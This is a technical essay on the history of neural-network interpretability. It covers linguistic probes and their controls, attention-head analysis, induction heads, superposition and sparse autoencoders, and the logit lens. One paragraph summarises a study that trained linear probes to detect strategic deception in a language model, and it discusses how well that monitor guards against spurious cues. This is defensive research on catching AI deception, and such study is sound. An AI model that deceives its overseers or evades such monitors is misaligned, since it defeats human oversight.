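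Accuracy on random tags depends partly on the representation, not only on the probe as the control-task method assumes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probe moved from a trained model to a random one.

### Counting the bits

Researchers using selectivity still had to choose a probe by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed replacing accuracy with a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to achieve it. If Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, the measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to know all the tags.

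In the version that is easier to use, Alice sends the tags in blocks. For the first block, 0.1% of the data, she has no model and spends $\log_2 K$ bits on each tag, where $K$ is the number of possible tags. Both of them then train the same probe on what Bob has received. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, they retrain on everything so far, and so on until Bob has all $n$ tags. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

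$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

A confident correct prediction adds almost no bits to the total, and a bad one adds many. If the activations are well organised for the task, the probe learns quickly and the total is small, but if it has to memorise each word separately, the early blocks add many bits.

On ELMo's first layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description length, which is the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Without a probe, the real tags would have taken about 5,100. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had the longer description length, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe settings on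 these embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones. For labelling phrases, it was 570 kilobits with trained ELMo and 1,081 with random weights. This makes it a better solution than selectivity, because one number addresses both earlier problems and hardly depends on the choice of probe.

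### Does BERT hold more information than the sentence?

A month later, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the whole enterprise. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a representation $R$ holds about a property $T$, they argued, then the right quantity is mutual information:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know the representation. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but the prediction error of any probe gives an upper limit for it, and better probes give tighter limits. So researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, which is the opposite of Hewitt and Liang's advice. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since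 people have to memorise words to learn a language.

Their second, more damaging argument is that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, as would a sharp photograph of the sentence. BERT computes the vectors from the sentence by a fixed procedure, so it can't add information. Two different sentences almost certainly never produce the same vectors, so one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, which means that no information is lost either.

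The experiments compared a multilingual BERT with fastText in eleven languages. FastText gives each word the same vector in every context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty of 3.61 bits fell to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT was ahead on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. In theory it can't contain less information than a fixed word vector, so the results in the other six must reflect the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data. On grammatical relations, BERT was ahead in every language, but its largest lead was 12%, in English. Parts of speech were the most popular test but a poor one, because context is hardly needed to identify the part of speech of most words.

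The argument implies that showing BERT "contains" syntax is not a discovery about BERT. It doesn't affect the claim that BERT makes syntax easier to extract, which is what most researchers meant. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this interpretation and urged the field to define ease of extraction properly. Description length is one such definition. The structural probe is used to test something related, which is whether the information appears in a specified form.

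### Probing since 2022

Yonatan Belinkov, who had helped to establish probing, reviewed it in *Probing Classifiers* (2022). Belinkov thought the method useful but listed several unsolved problems. It was unclear what a probe's accuracy should be compared with and how complex the probe should be. Probes test only for properties that the researcher has chosen in advance, and they don't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

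Researchers have continued to use linguistic probes and the controls for them. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected-layer measure to trace how syntax builds up across layers. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) reports selectivity for part-of-speech probes, using a control task designed like Hewitt and Liang's. Barez and colleagues include control tasks and selectivity in their 2026 survey.

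Safety researchers also use probes to look for dishonesty. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, trained linear probes on a Llama model's activations during honest and deceptive responses. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones in their tests. They checked the probe mainly on new situations and ordinary chat, rather than with random labels. Hewitt and Liang's random-label control would need some redesign here, because it relies on the same words recurring with the same tags, and whole responses rarely recur. Testing in new situations is a reasonable guard against memorisation, but a weaker one against the problem Adi and colleagues found with sentence length, where the probe used a cue that happened to correlate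 with the right answer.

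## What did each tradition learn about attention heads?

Researchers can read attention weights directly from a model's computation, without the training that a probe requires. From 2019, NLP researchers used these weights to work out what individual heads in BERT and in translation models do. They also argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The transformer circuits researchers instead began with the matrices inside each head, and in 2021 they described how two heads in different layers combine to continue a repeated pattern.

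### Heads that follow grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined all 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

The researchers looked for grammar by treating each head as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the head's prediction is whichever other word receives the most attention. They checked these predictions against annotated newspaper sentences. Because related words often stand at a fixed distance from each other, the researchers also scored, for comparison, a rule that always picks the word at the best fixed distance.

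| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No single head could parse whole sentences, and for some relations the best head barely beat a simple rule. One head linked expressions to an earlier mention of the same thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system. A small classifier that combined all the heads' attention weights with word embeddings did much better at parsing, finding the word that each word depends on 77% of the time. It scored 30% when the attention came from a BERT whose weights were random apart from the embeddings.

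More than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, which marks the end of a text and would get about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. In the direct-object head, for instance, words that aren't nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues guessed that attending to the separator lets a head do nothing when its function doesn't apply.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, were more sceptical about how much the heads reveal. They sorted attention maps into five recurring patterns, most of which showed attention to special tokens, neighbouring tokens or everything in the same sentence. Only the irregular maps seemed likely to reflect grammar or meaning, and the upper limit on their share of the total ranged from 32% to 61%, depending on the task. In 473 sentences annotated with the participants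 in an event, two of the 144 heads linked the participants to the word that described the event. Disabling either head didn't reduce accuracy on any task they tried, so a head can track a relation that the model doesn't need for a given task.

### How many heads does a model need?

Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing some heads improved BERT's performance, by up to 1.2 percentage points. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) systematically removed each of the 96 encoder heads in a translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations.

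Heads that are dispensable one by one may still matter together, since several can do the same work. To remove many at once, Michel and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a number $\xi_h$, normally 1, and measured how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ (its prediction error) was to that number:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

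They then removed heads in increasing order of $I_h$. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance fell sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more. They gave each of the 48 encoder heads in a translation model a gate $g_h$ that could close completely, and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

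$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{h}\big(1-P(g_h=0)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. With 38 of the 48 heads removed, the model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Michel and colleagues cut heads out of a finished model, whereas Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder, so the remaining heads could take over lost functions. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words did this and began to track grammatical relations as well. The second result therefore shows how few heads a model can work with, but not that the other 38 did nothing in the original.

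The heads that survived pruning longest mostly had a recognisable role. They attended to a neighbouring word, followed a grammatical relation or, in one case, picked out the rarest word in the sentence. The pruning penalty was the same for every head, so their survival is better evidence that specialised heads matter than their accuracy on annotated sentences. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why models both specialise and tolerate pruning: spreading relations over several heads reduces interference between those relations, up to the point where each head becomes too small.

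### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Many researchers displayed attention weights as a heat map over the input and took the words with the highest weights as the reason for the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice, mainly on recurrent networks. These networks turned each word into a vector, used attention to take a weighted average of the vectors, and classified the text from that average.

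If the heat map were a faithful explanation, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. But on film reviews, their rank correlation with gradients was only about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, yet random shuffling often made little difference. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights $\alpha'$ as different as possible from the originals $\alpha$ that left the prediction $\hat y$ almost the same:

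$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha'),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le 0.01$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of attention weights, and total variation distance (TVD) measures the difference between two sets of output probabilities. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted *waste*, while an alternative set highlighted *was* and gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that at most one of these sets could show the real reason for the prediction.

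Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the others. In networks that attended to whole sentences, the decision for 84% to 90% of documents stayed the same whether they removed the most-attended sentence or a random one. When they removed items in order until the decision changed, ordering by gradients usually required fewer removals than ordering by attention.

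Both studies found that attention did much better in networks that don't first mix information between words. After a recurrent network reads a review, the vector at *waste* also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on that position isn't the same as a high weight on the word.

Sarah Wiegreffe, who later co-wrote the history of the two communities with Saphra, answered Jain and Wallace the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). She and Pinter argued that a network learns to compute its attention weights as the rest of it is trained, so inserting different weights by hand for one text at a time doesn't produce an alternative model. They instead trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though they couldn't make the weights differ as much from the original's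 as Jain and Wallace had.

They also passed the weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. Some of the datasets were unsuitable for the debate because attention barely improved the networks' performance. On one news task, making all the weights equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

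Both sides of the exchange accepted that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction, so a heat map alone doesn't establish why a model made it. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the heat map could still be a plausible explanation, which is a lower standard than a faithful one. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone wanted attention to be faithful when saliency methods already existed.

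None of the three studies tested the multi-head attention of transformers. Clark and colleagues could also say that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it made a particular prediction. A head that tracks direct objects is a finding about BERT even if a given task doesn't use it. That defence is fair, but in making it they give up any claim about what the head contributes to the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as a useful source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the heads.

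### Two corrections for transformers

An attention weight is only one factor in what a head passes on. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O$$

so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. They proposed measuring the length of $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ instead of $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. In BERT, the separator token had large weights but short vectors, and its contribution was small. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that heads attend to it in order to do nothing.

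The other problem is that above the first layer, attention goes to vectors that already mix several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traced it back to the input with a method called attention rollout. They averaged the heads in each layer $\ell$ into one matrix $W_\ell$, gave half the weight to the token's own vector to account for the residual stream, and multiplied the layers together:

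$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

In the last layer of a small transformer trained on subject-verb agreement, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of blanking out each word was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a compressed version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, rollout raised the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13. Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as an approximation to what happens in the model.

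### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues built on the separation between where a head attends and what it copies. For each head, they combined the four matrices into two, one for each part:

$$W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top},\qquad W_{OV}=W_VW_O$$

The algebra had appeared in earlier work. Michel and colleagues had written a layer's output as a sum over heads, with the same products inside each term, and Kobayashi and colleagues had used a function $f$ that applies $W_{OV}$ and adds a constant.

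The new step was to express both matrices in terms of tokens. Let $W_E$ be the table of embeddings and $W_U$ the matrix that turns a final vector into scores for the vocabulary. In a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, each head then comes down to two tables:

$$W_E\,W_{QK}\,W_E^{\top}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

Row $a$, column $b$ of the first table shows how strongly token $a$ attends to token $b$. Row $b$, column $c$ of the second shows how much attending to $b$ raises the score of $c$ as the next token. Researchers can read these tables without running the model on any text.

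Researchers can also predict a model's mistakes from a head's weights. Suppose a head attends from both *in* and *at* back to *keep*, which helps the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". What the head copies depends only on *keep*, so it raises the probability of both *mind* and *bay* in either case, which also makes the model more likely to write "keep in bay". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind in their one-layer models.

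### How two heads continue "A B A B A"

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. For example, suppose the model has to predict the token that follows A B A B A.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that earlier token to the current position's vector. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 attends to positions whose record matches the current token, A.

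| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | B | A | B |
| Match for the search from position 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $t_{j-1}$ for the token before position $j$. The part of the attention score that matters is

$$s_{5j}\approx\frac{(e_A W_Q)\cdot\big(e_{t_{j-1}}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}W_K\big)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

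where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the previous-token head and the other matrices to the induction head. Training has made this large when $t_{j-1}$ is A. If the score were 5 at positions 2 and 4 and 0 elsewhere (made-up numbers), softmax would give those two positions weights of about 0.495 each. The induction head's own $W_{OV}$ copies the tokens it finds there, both of them B, and so raises the score for B as the next token.

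A single layer can't do this. A head that compared only the tokens themselves could find the earlier As, at positions 1 and 3, but copying from there would predict another A. The second head can find B by the token before it only because of the first head's output. Elhage and colleagues called this K-composition, because that output changes the keys, the vectors $x_jW_K$ that the second head searches.

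The mechanism also works on random tokens, where the model can't rely on having seen the sequence in training. This gives researchers a simple test. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, repeats a sequence of $N=1000$ tokens and measures the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

$$\text{induction score}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

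### Which parts were new?

Half of this circuit, the previous-token head, was already known. Clark and colleagues had found such heads in BERT, and Voita and colleagues had found them in translation models, where they were among the last heads to be pruned. It was also well established that heads specialise.

The BERT studies did not explain how one head uses another's output. Clark and colleagues' combined classifier added up the heads' attention weights like votes. Rollout connected the layers but took the attention patterns as given. It could trace attention from position 5 to positions 2 and 4, but could not explain why the head attends there, because that depends on what the first head copied. The circuits account explains the attention pattern itself and can be checked against the weights, though at first only in models much simpler than BERT.

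### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic then proposed, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text, without any change to its weights. They measured this ability as the model's average loss on the 500th token of a text minus its average loss on the 50th.

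Early in training, models with two or more layers went through a short period in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved abruptly, but one-layer models did not. To test whether the two changes were connected, the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which an earlier head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models then showed the same abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models after training also reduced in-context learning.

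The evidence was weaker for large models, the biggest of which had about 13 billion weights. For these, the researchers relied on the timing of the two changes, which could have had a common cause. In larger models, they found induction heads that also handled looser matches, such as a passage and its translation. That makes a broader role plausible, but doesn't show how much of in-context learning depends on these heads.

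Later studies suggest that induction heads matter but are not always the most important component. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found induction heads in a model of speech and text, and removing them substantially reduced in-context learning. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), all eight small models tested had strong induction heads, with scores from 0.87 to 0.98. Removing the strongest one impaired copying from the context, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. The abrupt change may also depend on the set-up. In the small models of *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), accuracy rose in jumps with one attention head per layer but smoothly with several.

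The answer also depends on what people mean by in-context learning. Many use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on three models. Both found that removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot learning, while removing induction heads did more harm on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares loss at early and late tokens. Olsson and colleagues' claim therefore holds up better for their own measure than for few-shot learning.

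## Were neurons, sparse features and vocabulary readouts discovered twice?

The work on induction heads went well beyond earlier studies of attention heads, but other results in mechanistic interpretability have closer precedents. Saphra and Wiegreffe think current research often reinvents the NLP tradition's methods and rediscovers its findings. We can check this against four cases: neurons with a recognisable meaning, sparse features, reading activations as words, and steering a model by adding vectors to its activations. We call two results "the same" if they differ mainly in the model or the amount of data. They are "overlapping" if they share a step or a finding but each has something important that the other lacks, and "different" if they share only a general idea.

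### Neurons with a meaning

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They used its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A threshold on one neuron classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Holding this neuron at a high or low value while the network wrote a review made the review positive or negative, so the neuron influenced the output as well as correlating with sentiment.

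NLP researchers soon searched for such neurons systematically. Fahim Dalvi and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on the activations of translation models and ranked the neurons by the weight each received. Some properties depended on a few neurons, while others were spread over many. Anthony Bau and colleagues (2019) ranked neurons without using labels. They trained several translation models and looked for neurons whose activations correlated with those of a neuron in another model, reasoning that separately trained models would all have to learn whatever translation requires. Removing the top-ranked neurons damaged the translations far more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. The researchers could also change the tense of a translation and, less reliably, gender and number by changing the activations of chosen neurons.

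Olah and colleagues followed in March 2020 with an essay on image circuits. They also studied single neurons, but they wanted to know how each neuron's response arises from the neurons before it. After tracing how InceptionV1 builds a car detector, they found that the next layer had no dedicated car neuron and instead spread the information about cars over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They called neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

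Three months later, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas reached a similar conclusion by another route. They described each neuron with a logical formula over human concepts, such as "water and not blue", and searched for the formula that best matched the neuron's activity. If $N$ is the set of places where the neuron is active and $C$ the set where the formula is true, they maximised

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|N\cap C|}{|N\cup C|}$$

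which is 1 for a perfect match. They applied this to an image classifier and to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In nearly a third of the image neurons they checked by hand, the best formula joined concepts with no obvious connection. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google found a related trap in BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often had a clear theme, but in a different collection of texts the same neuron appeared to have a different theme.

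These neuron studies overlap. By March 2020, researchers studying language networks had already found meaningful neurons and shown that changing them changes the output. The Circuits work added an explanation of a neuron's behaviour in terms of its input weights, which none of the language studies had attempted. The two groups noticed polysemantic neurons within a few months of each other, although Olah had already published examples from image models in 2017.

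### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic researchers offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network may have to represent more features than it has neurons. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can give each feature its own direction in activation space and let the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

Suppose a network has two neurons and five features, whose directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.19, while feature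 2, which lies between them, has 0.62. The same rule then picks out feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3.

Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time. In the Anthropic experiments, a small network with two dimensions represented only two of five features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neither neuron in the pentagon matches a single feature, so someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would see each respond to several unrelated features.

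One possible solution would be to train models without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over three tokens, so its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always spreads its probability evenly over two tokens, which gives a lower loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The researchers therefore left the model unchanged and looked for the feature directions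 after training.

### Sparse coding of word embeddings

NLP researchers had been searching for such directions in word embeddings since at least 2015. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one vector, whatever its context, and the individual dimensions of these vectors rarely mean anything to a reader. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues rewrote the vectors with sparse coding, a technique already in use in neuroscience and image processing. It expresses each vector $x_i$ as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary, the $m$ columns of a matrix $D$:

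$$\min_{D,\,a}\ \sum_i\Big(\lVert x_i-Da_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\Big)$$

The coefficients in $a_i$ give the amount of each entry in $x_i$. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries in use but makes the reconstruction worse. $m$ is usually larger than the number of dimensions in $x_i$.

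Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, replaced the penalty with a fixed limit of five entries per word. They learned about 2,000 entries from 300-dimensional vectors, and wanted to know what happens to a word with several meanings. Under a simple statistical model of how text arises, they proved that its vector is approximately an average of the vectors its meanings would have had separately, weighted by how often each occurs. For a word with two meanings that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times,

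$$v\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2$$

They described the meanings as lying "in linear superposition". To test the result, they merged random pairs of words into invented words, so that each invented word had two known meanings, and trained its vector on the altered text. With ten such pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained and predicted GloVe vectors was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. It was still 0.77 after they replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. For the real word *tie*, the five dictionary entries were close to words about clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The fifth entry is a mistake, as fifth entries often were.

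Word meanings and network features overlap for different reasons. The word *tie* has a single vector for all its uses, so training averages its meanings even though usually only one applies at a time. In a transformer, many features can be active in the same vector at once. But in both cases researchers have to recover many directions from far fewer dimensions, and the same mathematics applies.

### The first sparse autoencoders for language

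Sparse coding has to search for the best coefficients separately for every vector. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained a sparse autoencoder instead, which computes them in one step. In its common form,

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=Da+b_d$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most of $a$ at zero. Subramanian and colleagues also capped the coefficients at 1. They trained on 15,000 word vectors, turning 300 dimensions into 1,000.

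To test whether the new dimensions made sense, Subramanian and colleagues showed people the four words with the highest values on a dimension plus one intruder, and asked them to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People succeeded 23% of the time with the original GloVe dimensions, 28% with Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding, and 68% with the autoencoder. Subramanian and colleagues also tried the penalty in the formula above, but preferred their own, which pushes each value towards either 0 or 1. Anthropic's later sparse autoencoders used the simpler penalty from the formula.

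Someone still had to look at each dimension and work out what it meant. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoided this by choosing the dictionary in advance. Its entries were 3,000 real words and 11 directions for grammatical properties, so each came with a label. The equation for *carbon* begins with 0.79 × *nitrogen* and includes 0.30 × *fossil* and 0.13 × *wood*. But the labels were not always reliable. The words with the highest values on the *shall* dimension included *henceforth*, *herein* and *hereafter*, so it probably represented a formal, slightly archaic tone. Rebuilding the vectors from the equations also lost information. With about 20 entries per word, accuracy on analogy problems was 33%, compared with 88% for the original vectors.

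In March 2021, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues) applied sparse coding to a transformer, learning one dictionary for the activations of all 12 layers of BERT. Over successive layers, one entry gradually came to represent *left* as a verb, as in "he left the outsiders". In the input embeddings, its coefficient was no higher for the verb than for other uses of *left*, but by layer 4 it separated the two almost completely. A classifier given only this coefficient reached an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model trained specifically for tagging.

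Unlike probes, the dictionary could reveal patterns nobody had thought to look for. One entry responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". Another responded to repeated passages, whatever their content. Yun and colleagues suggested studying how attention produces this last pattern, nine months before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads. Yun and colleagues tested their interpretations by editing the text and observing the coefficients, but they did not change the coefficients to see how BERT's output would change.

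### What scale changed

Adly Templeton, who wrote *Word Equations* at Williams College, later moved to Anthropic and was a lead author of the company's two best-known papers on sparse autoencoders.

The first of these, by Bricken and colleagues, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They said that the decomposition was not new, and cited Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Yun. They had tried several classic dictionary-learning methods and chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it could handle 8 billion activations, about half a million times as many vectors as Subramanian and colleagues used. They also worried that more powerful methods might recover features that the model itself could not access.

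Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also in response to polysemantic neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

| Work | Vectors decomposed | Dimensions | Dictionary entries |
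|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Word embeddings | 300 | About 2,000 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Word embeddings | 300 | 1,000 |
| Templeton | Word embeddings | 300 | 3,011 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Feed-forward activations, one-layer model | 512 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Middle-layer activations, Claude 3 Sonnet | Undisclosed | About 1, 4 and 34 million |

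Larger dictionaries divided broad features into narrower ones. In a dictionary with 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In one with 4,096 entries they found three, one of which responded specifically to base64 that decodes to readable text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and compared the two, much as Bau and colleagues had compared neurons. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

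Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The researchers could also change a feature while the model was running, which isn't possible with a list of word vectors because it produces no text. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that mattered most for the answer, Sacramento, included ones for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so it would have been easy to miss in a list of the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues called this a somewhat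 cherry-picked case, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

Both traditions use the same sparse-coding method. Before Anthropic's work, Subramanian and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder, and Yun and colleagues had applied sparse coding to transformer activations. Anthropic added the engineering needed for much larger dictionaries and evidence that the features influence a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders have since done badly on some tests, but those results don't affect who had the idea first.

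### Reading activations as words

In this case the blog post came first. In August 2020, a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist described the logit lens on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Nostalgebraist took the matrix $W_U$, which GPT-2 uses to turn its last vector into scores for the vocabulary, and applied it to the vectors from earlier layers:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(x^{(\ell)})\,W_U\big)$$

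Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the prediction GPT-2 would make if it stopped at that layer. The readouts soon stopped resembling the input token and became plausible guesses about the next token, which later layers refined. Unlike a probe, the method needs no training, because it uses the model's existing classifier.

That December, Mor Geva and colleagues posted *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which appeared in 2021 at EMNLP, a major NLP conference. They treated each feed-forward neuron as a key-value pair. The neuron's column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a key that detects a pattern in the input, and its row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is a value that the layer adds when the pattern is present.

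They took 160 keys at random from a 16-layer language model and asked NLP graduate students to look for patterns in the texts that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. A key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to texts about television shows. Lower layers mostly had surface patterns like the first example, while upper layers had more patterns based on meaning.

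Geva and colleagues interpreted the values by multiplying them by the output matrix, as nostalgebraist had done with whole activations. In the lower layers, a value's top word almost never matched the word that came next in the text that most activated its key. In the upper layers it did up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but thousands of times better than chance.

The two methods complement each other because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The logit lens reads the running total and shows the layer at which a prediction emerges. Geva and colleagues read what single neurons add to that total, and their method can indicate which neurons promoted the prediction.

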